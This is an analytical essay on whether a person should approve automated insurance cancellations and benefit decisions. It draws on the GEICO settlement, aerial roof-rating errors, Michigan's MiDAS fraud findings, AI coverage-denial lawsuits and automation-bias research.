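Software is free of noise only once a model has been chosen. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, starts from the fact that models with similar overall accuracy can give different predictions for the same person. An insurer's model will treat Dahl the same way every time, but an equally good model might have kept him insured. The choice of model is then arbitrary, as the noise audits found the choice of underwriter to be, and no customer can see it. The company can check for this with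 little effort by running several equally accurate models on every house it is about to drop and sending an underwriter the files on which their predictions differ.

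## The case for a person's approval before coverage is taken away

An insurer that runs several models on each house it plans to drop will catch some doubtful cases, but the models all use the same file. If the photograph in Tom Dahl's file shows his neighbour's roof, the models may agree and still be wrong about his house. Dahl could spot the mistake in seconds if somebody showed him the picture.

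Supporters of human approval argue that a person should review the case before a policy ends, not only after the owner complains. A risk score is an estimate, so any threshold low enough to catch dangerous houses will also catch some safe ones. The owners of those houses often have information that is missing from the model's data, such as the date of a roof repair. If the insurer cancels before hearing from them, they can be left without cover in the meantime, and reinstating the policy may not undo the damage. The company also owes them an explanation from someone with the power to change the decision.

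### A cancellation in West Philadelphia

In May 2026 Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, announced an agreement with GEICO, the state's third-largest insurer of private cars according to Insurance Journal. The agreement followed a complaint from a West Philadelphia woman who had recently bought a policy. GEICO puts new customers through a standard 60-day review, and a tool with AI features selected her for further checks. The company demanded more documents and threatened to cancel her policy if she didn't provide them.

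In *Pennsylvania AG Settles with GEICO over Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Clark Hill (2026) describes a GEICO customer who believed she had sent the company what it wanted. GEICO found her response insufficient, but nobody told her, and the company cancelled her policy. Unaware of this, she kept driving uninsured.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *AG Sunday and GEICO Agree on Improvements to Remedy Customer Confusion* (2026), lists what the company agreed to do:

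- follow the state insurance department's guidance on insurers' use of AI
- give new customers selected for review an extra week to send their documents
- accept one proof of residency instead of two
- accept a copy of a current driver's licence as that proof, if its address matches the policy
- train customer service staff in the new requirements and in explaining the process clearly

The settlement is not an admission that GEICO broke the law.

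The tool may have had a poor reason for selecting her. The state worried that the process was likely to confuse lower-income customers picked for review, but it did not explain what criteria the tool uses. Even a well-founded flag could have led to the same result, because a flag only started the review. She lost her insurance because her documents were inadequate and, the state alleged, GEICO's last message did not make that clear. Clark Hill's lawyers also read the case as a complaint about how the company dealt with its customer, as well as about its use of AI.

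The process resembles rules C and F in the invented table, where the insurer requests documents by a deadline and drops the customer when it passes. If an employee had been required to approve the flag, they would have seen a new customer due for a routine check and probably agreed. But an employee who had to approve the cancellation could have seen that she had been trying to comply, and called her. The Attorney General's office has not said whether a person or a program cancelled her coverage.

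GEICO changed the deadline, the paperwork and the training, but none of the published terms requires a person to approve cancellations. The changes may prevent more mistakes of this kind than a reviewer would, and they cost less. However, they would not help a customer whose documents were lost in the post.

### Roofs seen from the air

Evan Phillippe had insured a 1915 bungalow in Alameda, California, with Liberty Mutual for 16 years when the company wrote that it would not renew the policy. It gave "algae/mildew/mold/moss" as the reason. Phillippe sees the roof up close every year when he hangs holiday lights, and he thought it was in good shape.

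Reporters from The San Francisco Standard interviewed more than 25 homeowners with notices like his. Insurers had often relied on low-resolution aerial or satellite pictures and mistaken discoloured patches and shadows for damage. Sarah Burdick, in Santa Cruz, received a photograph of a neighbour's roof. Adam Tow had four contractors inspect a roof that Liberty Mutual had rated as poor, and all four found it in good condition.

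Regulators in other states have seen the same kinds of mistake. In *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery*, the Pennsylvania Insurance Department reported that the images that led to complaints often showed only streaks or discolouration, and some barely identified the house. *Use of Aerial Imagery by Homeowners Insurers*, issued by the Maine Bureau of Insurance in March 2025, describes reports from homeowners that insurers had used pictures of the wrong property or pictures more than 18 months old. In *AB 75* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a former Farmers Insurance agent who described a house flagged for overhanging branches that were really shadows.

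Owners who object don't always get an answer. State Farm sent Linda Bennett of Santa Ana, California, a letter telling her to replace her roof or lose her policy. She put the cost at $20,000 to $50,000. A roofing contractor told her the roof was in good condition and could last up to nine more years, but she failed to get the company to change its assessment. She then contacted a television station. After the station got in touch with State Farm, the company dropped the demand and renewed her policy from May 1, as ABC7 reported in *State Farm reverses course, renews OC homeowner's policy* (2026). Bennett believes the company judged the roof from aerial images, but its reasons for the original letter remain unclear.

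Insurers have good reasons to use these pictures. They can check far more roofs from the air than by sending inspectors, and the Maine regulator, despite its warnings, accepts that aerial images save time and offer a safe way to evaluate a property. Verisk, which sells such images and the software that analyzes them, argues that inspectors on the ground often miss pooling water and missing materials, according to Carrier Management's *Verisk roof claims topped 30b in 2024*. Liberty Mutual told the San Francisco reporters that the pictures reveal problems owners may not know about.

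The ratings are also correlated with losses. According to Carrier Management's *How data driven roof insights are helping carriers better manage property risk*, Verisk's analysts rated the roofs of 38% of US homes as moderate to poor and found that loss costs were about 60% higher for these homes than for homes with good roofs. Another vendor, CAPE Analytics, studied 700,000 claims for *CAPE Roof Condition Rating* and found that the worst-rated roofs had a loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums) for wind damage four times that of the best-rated roofs.

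A vendor can get such a result even if many of its individual ratings are wrong. Suppose every house pays the same premium, and half of the roofs in the worst category are as good as the best. If the other half cause seven times the losses of a good roof, the category averages four times the losses of a good roof, since (7 + 1) / 2 = 4. An insurer can set a sound average price for that group, but if it drops everyone in the group, half of the people who lose coverage have excellent roofs.

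No one seems to have published an independent measurement of how often these roof ratings are wrong. An insurer could get one by sending inspectors to a random sample of the roofs its software flagged, and to some that it passed. Complaints can't show the error rate, because satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator and the reporters sought out people who had received notices. In an Insurance Research Council survey, which covered homeowners' concerns and not actual errors, 31% named accuracy as their biggest worry about aerial images, more than named privacy.

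Insurers declined to renew 2,019,799 home policies in 2024, about 20 in every 1,000, up from 1,088,756 in 2022 (Foster, 2026, *Home insurers declined to renew 2,019,799 homeowners policies in 2024*). These national figures don't separate out the causes. Wildfire, storm losses and building costs may account for much of the rise, and nobody has published the share of non-renewals that began with a photograph.

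Sharper pictures would help only up to a point. *TileNet* (2026), a paper on inspecting flat roofs by drone, warns that defects and healthy installations often look alike, so even labelling the training pictures takes expert knowledge. A stain might come from a leak or from fallen leaves, and someone may have to go up on the roof or ask the owner.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The best-documented case of automatic decisions made without a person's approval comes from unemployment benefits. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with employers' records and could find a claimant guilty of fraud by itself. MiDAS used condition-action rules arranged in branches rather than a learned model. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo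 et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), noted that it ran on these "logic trees".

In an earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarized the plaintiffs' account of the process. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported them weekly. MiDAS divided the quarterly total evenly among the weeks. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job, and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,500. MiDAS spreads that over 13 weeks, or $500 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks without work.

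The mismatch triggered a questionnaire with questions such as whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but no explanation of what had raised the suspicion. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had ten days to reply. Because MiDAS was examining claims up to six years old, some questionnaires went to web accounts that people had stopped using. Claimants who did not answer in time were found to have committed fraud by default. The agency could then demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a claimant who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

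*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press report republished by Government Technology, found that MiDAS also lacked documents that the agency already had. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a filing system that MiDAS could not read. Robert Kester correctly reported quitting a job in August 2013, and the agency refused him benefits for that reason, but MiDAS still accused him of fraud.

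The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS is 93%. The system flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of them in 2016 and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The computer alone had decided these cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The 93% therefore applies only to the computer-only cases the state had reviewed by then, about two-fifths of all those flagged.

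A later and larger count gives lower figures. By August 2017 the state had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) puts the results as follows:

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

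Together these percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. In most of them, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The computer had often flagged a real mismatch but wrongly classified it as fraud. This mattered to claimants because an honest mistake does not carry the fourfold penalty.

The table doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors, because the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. A 44% reversal rate is also very bad for findings that a person had supposedly examined.

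Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with averages. From 2015, the federal government compared the income welfare recipients reported every two weeks with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. A person who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to owe thousands of dollars. The government told people to find payslips, sometimes years old, to disprove an estimate that nobody had checked. It raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people before conceding in court in November 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. It later repaid the money, and in 2023 a royal commission found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

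### Facts outside the file

Michigan's reviewers recorded why they reversed findings, which gives a rare measure of how much missing facts mattered. By May 2017 they had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and overturned 6,872. In 15% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, information had arrived after the original decision, but nobody had reconsidered the case. More than a fifth of the reversals, about 1,500 cases, were therefore based on facts the agency didn't have when it made its original decision.

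The most common reason was wage averaging, at 72%. This was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An employee who followed that practice would have made the same wrong findings as the software, but more slowly.

An approver therefore needs permission to depart from the rule and a way to reach the customer. A reviewer who can't reach the customer has only the same blurred photograph that the model used. Homeowners' experience suggests that contact can settle disputes quickly. When the drone photographer Anne Kohler took close-up pictures of a roof for a couple whose insurer had dropped them, their broker reinstated the policy within an hour of receiving the pictures. The Maine regulator notes that many disputes end before the hearing once the owner has a chance to provide better information.

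Contacting the policyholder doesn't always work well. People give self-serving accounts, and an owner who says the roof is fine may be wrong. An insurer can reasonably ask for a photograph or an invoice, but it should ask for something the person could produce. Kira Harvath's broker advised her to send pictures of her roof repairs, and she wondered how she could prove that she had removed mould that had never been there.

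An insurer could hear from its customers without employing a reviewer by sending every owner the image, a simple form and two months to reply. Pennsylvania's insurance department urged companies to inspect unclear damage and let owners respond, and complaints there have fallen, according to *Insurance Department Notice*, a presentation by one of the state's regulators (Buono, 2025). Buono added that the department needed more time to understand the effect. A form would serve most homeowners well, but like the online questionnaires in Michigan, it would fail those who don't see it. Supporters of human approval worry chiefly about what the insurer does when no reply comes.

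### When a correction comes too late

A driver whose policy is wrongly cancelled for a month may lose nothing if she has no accident, but if she hits somebody, she could owe more than she will ever earn. The average harm from a wrong cancellation may therefore be small even though the worst cases are ruinous. An insurer that only counts complaints will miss most of this harm.

Other harms come from the notice itself. Tim Beloney paid $4,000 to resurface a roof less than two years old so that he could keep his policy. Ellen Ramirez replaced a roof that a contractor expected to last another five years. An insurer that later admits its mistake can restore a policy, but it can't undo the work already done on the roof.

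A record of the decision can also reach other insurers. In Pennsylvania, a homeowner named Emerick shopped around after his insurer moved to drop him over aerial images and learned that he was already "red-flagged". The only company willing to consider him wanted nearly $1,000 more a year, with more than double the deductible and no cover for the roofs of his two detached garages, United Policyholders reports in *11 Investigates gets homeowners insurance reinstated for family almost dropped*. Phillippe, by contrast, found another insurer at the same price, at least for the first year.

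In Michigan the corrections took years. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, alleged that a false finding had led to her eviction. Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, said one had driven her into bankruptcy. The state eventually agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, but when the University of Michigan (2024) published an account of the case, claimants had been waiting nearly nine years for the money. The account's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused looks too high, because the agency had earlier given the same number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including those it later confirmed as fraud.

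An error does much less harm when the customer has notice. California insurers must tell a homeowner of a non-renewal at least 75 days before the policy ends, which leaves time to protest or find other cover. The argument from lasting harm is therefore weaker for non-renewals than for policies that end mid-term, but it still has some force because the owner has to pay for the protest. Erast Dasari, who inspects roofs in the Bay Area and finds most of those with notices in fine shape, charges at least $685 for an inspection and report. Suppose an underwriter costs the company $60 an hour and spends half an hour on each file, including a call to the owner. Checking a file before sending the letter then costs the company $30, and some customers spend more than twenty times that amount when the company skips the check.

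### Someone who can answer for it

Even a correct decision to end a policy calls for an explanation. Owners can do very little with a phrase picked from a drop-down menu. If they are told that the roof has lost a third of its shingles, they can repair it, dispute the finding or look for another insurer. Answering for a decision means giving reasons specific to the case, listening to the owner's reply, and having the authority to change the decision if the reply is good.

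Supporters of automatic rules can reasonably say that somebody already answers for them. An executive approves the rule, and a regulator may examine it. The company remains legally responsible for what its software does, including software bought from a vendor, as Clark Hill's lawyers point out in their account of the Pennsylvania guidance. But the executive who approved a rule about roof damage can explain only why damaged roofs matter, and Burdick needed somebody to explain why the company mistook her neighbour's roof for hers.

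When the Free Press asked whether the Michigan agency had failed to import some of its old records into MiDAS, a spokesman replied, "That's a very technical question". He promised to look for an answer but never gave one, despite repeated requests.

The courts did not settle it either. Cahoo and others sued three contractors, twelve of the contractors' staff and seven agency employees, since the state was immune from a claim for damages. Judges dismissed all but two of the agency employees. In the 2023 appeal, which FindLaw publishes as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the last two, both supervisors, won on qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated clearly established law. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that each had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money. The ruling therefore doesn't excuse everything MiDAS did,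 but it does show how hard it is to hold an individual responsible for an automated decision.

Public opinion supports this argument less than one might expect. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States how acceptable they found human and automated decisions. Participants clearly preferred humans for mortgages and hiring, and by a smaller margin for prison sentences. For medical insurance, 49% found human decisions acceptable and 48% found automated ones acceptable, which was not a significant difference. But that scenario was about whether a customer pays a high or low premium, and people might answer differently about losing their insurance. In their comments, participants worried that they could not appeal a risk assessment without knowing the reasons for it.

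### Wrong cancellations before software

Human staff have long cancelled insurance policies wrongly. In October 2026, New Jersey ordered GEICO to refund more than $10.5 million to policyholders, and state investigators found that the company's violations included cancelling policies for unsupported reasons. Nothing in PhillyVoice's *New Jersey orders Geico to pay $10.5 million in refunds* (2026) suggests that AI was involved. If people and software both make these mistakes, an opponent of mandatory approval may ask why only the software's decisions should require it.

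MiDAS flagged about 2,400 cases a month. To accuse people of fraud at that rate using staff, the agency would have had to hire and train many investigators, and that cost used to limit the number of accusations. Once each accusation cost almost nothing, the agency could go back through six years of old claims, and it had a financial reason to do so. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

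Automatic decisions are also fast enough that an error can spread before the first complaint arrives. On April 29, 2014, an administrative law judge threw out the finding against Kester and blamed a glitch in MiDAS. Other judges reported similar problems that spring and summer. The agency let the system keep deciding fraud cases by itself until August 2015. At its average rate, it would have flagged roughly 37,000 more cases between the ruling and that date.

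Those judges noticed the problem because each of them had one claimant's documents on the desk and had to write down a reason. When employees make the accusations, one of them does the same before the letter goes out. That employee may be careless or overworked, and may follow a bad rule for years. But if fifty employees keep seeing claimants accused over weeks when the claimants had no job, any of the fifty could ask whether the rule makes sense. MiDAS removed those opportunities, which left the few people who appealed to notice the problem.

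Mandatory approval would restore that moment, provided the approver uses it. Liberty Mutual told The San Francisco Standard that people, not software, make its underwriting decisions and that an employee reviews every case. If so, an employee looked at Adam Tow's file before the company rated his roof as poor.

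## The case that human review often protects nobody

A review of Tow's file by a Liberty Mutual employee would probably not have saved his policy. A reviewer who sees only the photograph that the software rated will probably also see a bad roof, and one with several hundred files to clear by evening may not open the photograph at all. In either case, the company can truthfully say that a person reviewed the decision.

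Some critics believe that much human review protects nobody. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Rules that require human oversight work only if people can spot a computer's mistakes, and Green argues that they mostly can't. He adds that the rules do harm of their own, because they make a faulty system look safe and leave the reviewer to take the blame when it fails.

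### What an oversight rule assumes

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid agencies from leaving a decision entirely to software, and an agency can comply by having an employee click "approve". Others require that staff be free to depart from the software's advice, but Green cites evidence that people often accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones. The strictest policies require "meaningful" review. Green doubts that this solves the problem, because the usual ways of making review meaningful, such as explaining the software's output, don't reliably help people find its errors.

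Human review can fail to protect people even when reviewers are diligent. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 100 non-renewals, of which 20 are mistakes. An underwriter reads them all carefully and reverses five, but can't tell the good decisions from the bad ones. On average, one of those reversals corrects a mistake, and the other four renew policies that should have ended. The remaining 19 mistakes go through, but the company can report that its staff overrode the software in 5% of cases, which sounds like evidence of independent judgement.

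A better measure compares how often the reviewer overrides wrong decisions with how often the same reviewer overrides right ones:

protection = share of wrong decisions overridden − share of right decisions overridden

The underwriter above overrides 5% of the mistakes and 5% of the sound decisions, so the protection is zero. It is also zero for someone who approves everything and for someone who rejects everything. An underwriter who reversed 12 of the 20 mistakes and four of the 80 sound decisions would score 60% minus 5%, or 55 percentage points.

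Few companies can calculate this figure, because they would have to know which decisions were wrong. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled were reversed, but that is only part of the information needed, because nobody knows how many false accusations those investigators had stopped.

Green also argues that human review leaves vendors and agencies little reason to fix the software, because the vendor can say that it only advises and the agency can say that a person decides. A legislature that might have refused to let software decide alone may accept the same software if an employee reviews its output. This argument is plausible but harder to test than the claim about reviewers' abilities. Showing that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse software would require comparing agencies that have such rules with agencies that don't, which a survey of policies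 can't do.

Before an agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy asks of them, and submit both for public approval. Green also described a more ordinary obstacle to the Financial Times, in remarks repeated by Hindi (2025) in *Green*. Overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to get through.

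### Where the blame lands

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the shifting of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control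 room without a direct water gauge, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks with a pipe they knew kept clogging.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up, which makes a stall worse. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

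In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

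Elish doesn't claim that the human operator always takes the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known what the machine was doing, and by the time the press reported the overdoses, investigators had already traced them to the software after months of inquiry.

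Unlike a plane crash, a wrongly cancelled policy comes to light slowly, as the Therac-25 radiation overdoses did, and the underwriter who approved the cancellation gets little press attention. An insurer's reviewers will therefore probably take less public blame than pilots do. The company may still use them as a defence, since it can answer a complaint about its software by pointing out that a person made the decision.

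### Reviewers at health insurers

Patients have sued three large US health insurers, alleging that the insurers' reviewers did not really review their claims. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx, software that compares the treatment on a medical claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two don't match. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputes this. If the plaintiffs are right, the doctors' medical training and authority to reject a denial did not protect these patients, because the doctors never read their files.

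The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth acquired it in 2020 when it bought naviHealth for over $1 billion. The families of two dead patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth. Their *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the company of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care it owed to elderly members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal health programme for older people.

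UnitedHealth responds that people make the decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, said the company uses the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need and bases coverage on federal criteria and the plan's terms, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

That answer would mean little if staff had to agree with the guide. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who thought someone needed three days more than projected could not grant them and still meet the goal. If it applied to the average across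 many patients, the employee had more room but would have had to offset longer stays with shorter ones. In either case, the company could accurately say that the tool did not make coverage decisions.

The most repeated figure from the case is a 90% error rate. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes this allegation alongside the claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both figures come from the plaintiffs, and no court has confirmed either. If the 90% is the share of appeals that succeeded, then for every 100,000 denials, about 200 people appealed and 180 won. Those results are weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. They do suggest that whoever approved the 180 overturned denials missed something that the next reader found.

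The case has moved slowly. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about the tool (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). These include records of whether the tool's makers designed it to override doctors' clinical judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

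*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, argues that nominal review also made members' policies worth less than they cost, because members paid premiums partly for a promised claims-review process and got nH Predict instead. On this theory, even members who never had a claim denied lost money. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which shields prices filed with a regulator from challenge in court, but the plaintiffs say it raised this defence too late.

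The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The main factual question, how much UnitedHealth's staff could and did depart from the tool, was therefore still open in early December 2026. The Georgetown Litigation Tracker listed briefing as ongoing in May 2025 in the suits against Humana and Cigna, which are in federal courts in Kentucky and California.

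### What experiments found

Psychologists have studied the same weakness outside the courts. They call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and ignore available information that contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false alarm. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase the bias, and having to answer for the result seems to reduce it. Some people instead show algorithm aversion, which means they stop trusting software after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are.

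Green and Chen (2020) summarised two sets of online experiments in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They paid members of the public to predict from short profiles which criminal defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, or which loan applicants would fail to repay. Some participants also saw a statistical model's prediction.

The model's prediction made people more accurate in almost every version of the experiment. But participants could not judge the accuracy of the model's predictions or their own. In all but one condition, they relied on the model as much when it was doing badly as when it was doing well, so they would have scored close to zero on the measure of protection above. When the model's score was higher than a participant would otherwise have given, it also influenced predictions about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about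 white defendants.

Green and Chen expect an "empty cycle of oversight", in which an agency brings in an algorithm because its staff make poor predictions, then asks the same staff to check it.

Two other online experiments used COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In the first, 225 people judged 40 real defendants. Those who saw only the defendants' profiles were right 54.2% of the time, and those who also saw the COMPAS score were right 51.0% of the time. The difference was not significant. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time. A written warning about the program's possible racial bias, based on wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court, made no significant difference either.

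The second experiment showed that people did take the score into account. The experimenters altered the scores, which run up to 10, lowering them three points for one group and raising them three points for the other. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and the second group rated the same defendants at 5.96. The difference between the groups' ratings was a little over half the difference between the false scores they saw. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they have been shown and don't move far enough away from it. So people relied on the score enough for false scores to mislead them, but added enough error of their own to lose the benefit of accurate ones.

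These experiments are several years old, and the participants were online recruits paid a few dollars at most to read about strangers. An experienced underwriter reviewing a modern model could do better or worse. Green and Chen warn that such experiments can't replace studies of real workplaces.

Professional experience does not remove the anchoring effect, though. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a house and read a booklet about it that gave either a high or a low asking price. The agents' valuations shifted by 41% of the difference between the two prices, compared with 48% for business students with no experience. In a later experiment, judges rolled rigged dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number proposed eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low one.

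Evidence from real courts is more mixed. Judges in Maryland sometimes received sentencing recommendations that someone had miscalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that for violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient by mistake but discount those that were too harsh. The judges apparently noticed, or at least disliked, some errors and let others through.

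### The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence against Green's view comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Green cites it as a contrary finding. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each case, which means a social worker investigates it. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case. A fault that nobody noticed at first made many of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the staff's decisions with the scores the software should have produced.

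The tool contains two models. One produces the placement score, which estimates the chance that the county will later remove a child from the home. The other estimates the chance of another call about the same child. The screen shows the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the case also gets a "mandatory screen-in" flag.

Suppose a call concerns two children. Their placement scores are 12 and 17, and their scores for the risk of another call are 15 and 19. The screen shows 19, but there is no flag because the highest placement score is 17. If the second child's placement score were 18, the call would be flagged and the screen would still show 19.

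Despite its name, the flag let the call worker decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. This condition-action rule keeps a human in the loop but makes agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing.

The fault caused some of the tool's database queries to wrongly return zeros, so the model might, for instance, treat a family with a long history of contact with the county as having none. Staff saw the resulting "shown" score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later used the correct records to calculate an "assessed" score for each case. An error in this study therefore means a difference between the two scores, not that the model was wrong about the child.

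These figures exclude cases where the call workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. Up to the end of 2017, staff screened in 66% of the remaining flagged cases, so they departed from the software's recommendation about a third of the time, even though doing so required a supervisor's signature. They screened in 57% of the cases that were flagged only because of the fault.

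Staff therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags, against 34% of all flags. The nine-point difference roughly measures the protection they gave. It is well above zero but small, since more than half of the wrong flags still led to an investigation. Not all of those investigations were mistakes, because a family with a score below 18 can still warrant a visit.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a shown score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Among cases that should have had a flag, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' decisions suggest the staff were right. Of the screened-in cases with a shown score from 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose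 scores were too low and to 15% of the rest.

Staff took some account of the tool. The screen-in rate for cases that should have had a flag rose from 58% before they had the tool to 71% afterwards.

### A later look at the same calls

The same researchers went back to the data in a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It covers 10,946 calls from after the tool's launch and adjusts for the month, the kind of allegation and the habits of each call worker. It also reports how many calls had the wrong flag:

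| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault suppressed more than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared. The displayed score was exactly right in only about 22% of calls, although it was often close.

The evidence in the table is also lopsided, because the county's staff had nearly 2,000 opportunities to catch a danger that the software had missed and only 41 to resist a false alarm. With 41 calls, a screen-in rate of 57% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true rate could easily be the same as the 66% for flags in general.

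The later version confirms the original finding about missed dangers. When the shown score was too low, the odds that staff screened in the call were about 1.7 times those for calls with the same assessed score and no error. Once a social worker investigated, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were almost 2.8 times as high. Staff must therefore have used something other than the score on the screen.

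That doesn't quite mean that the call workers detected the fault. The fault did not affect calls at random, and the calls with scores that were too low seem to have been more serious than even the corrected scores indicated. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone would have screened in the case whether the score was 12 or 17. The result for the child is the same whether or not the worker noticed the fault.

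The results for false alarms were worse than in the first version. A wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and those investigations were less likely to find a family in need of services. With so few calls, neither result met the researchers' strict test of significance, but Fogliato and colleagues read them as a hint of automation bias where the software required a supervisor's approval to disagree with it.

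This limits what an insurer can learn from Allegheny County. When software wrongly proposes to end Tom Dahl's policy, the underwriter has to resist a false alarm. The hotline's staff proved good at a different task, noticing dangers that the software had not pointed out. Those skills would help an insurer find bad roofs that its model had missed, but they would not protect a customer whose sound roof the model had wrongly flagged.

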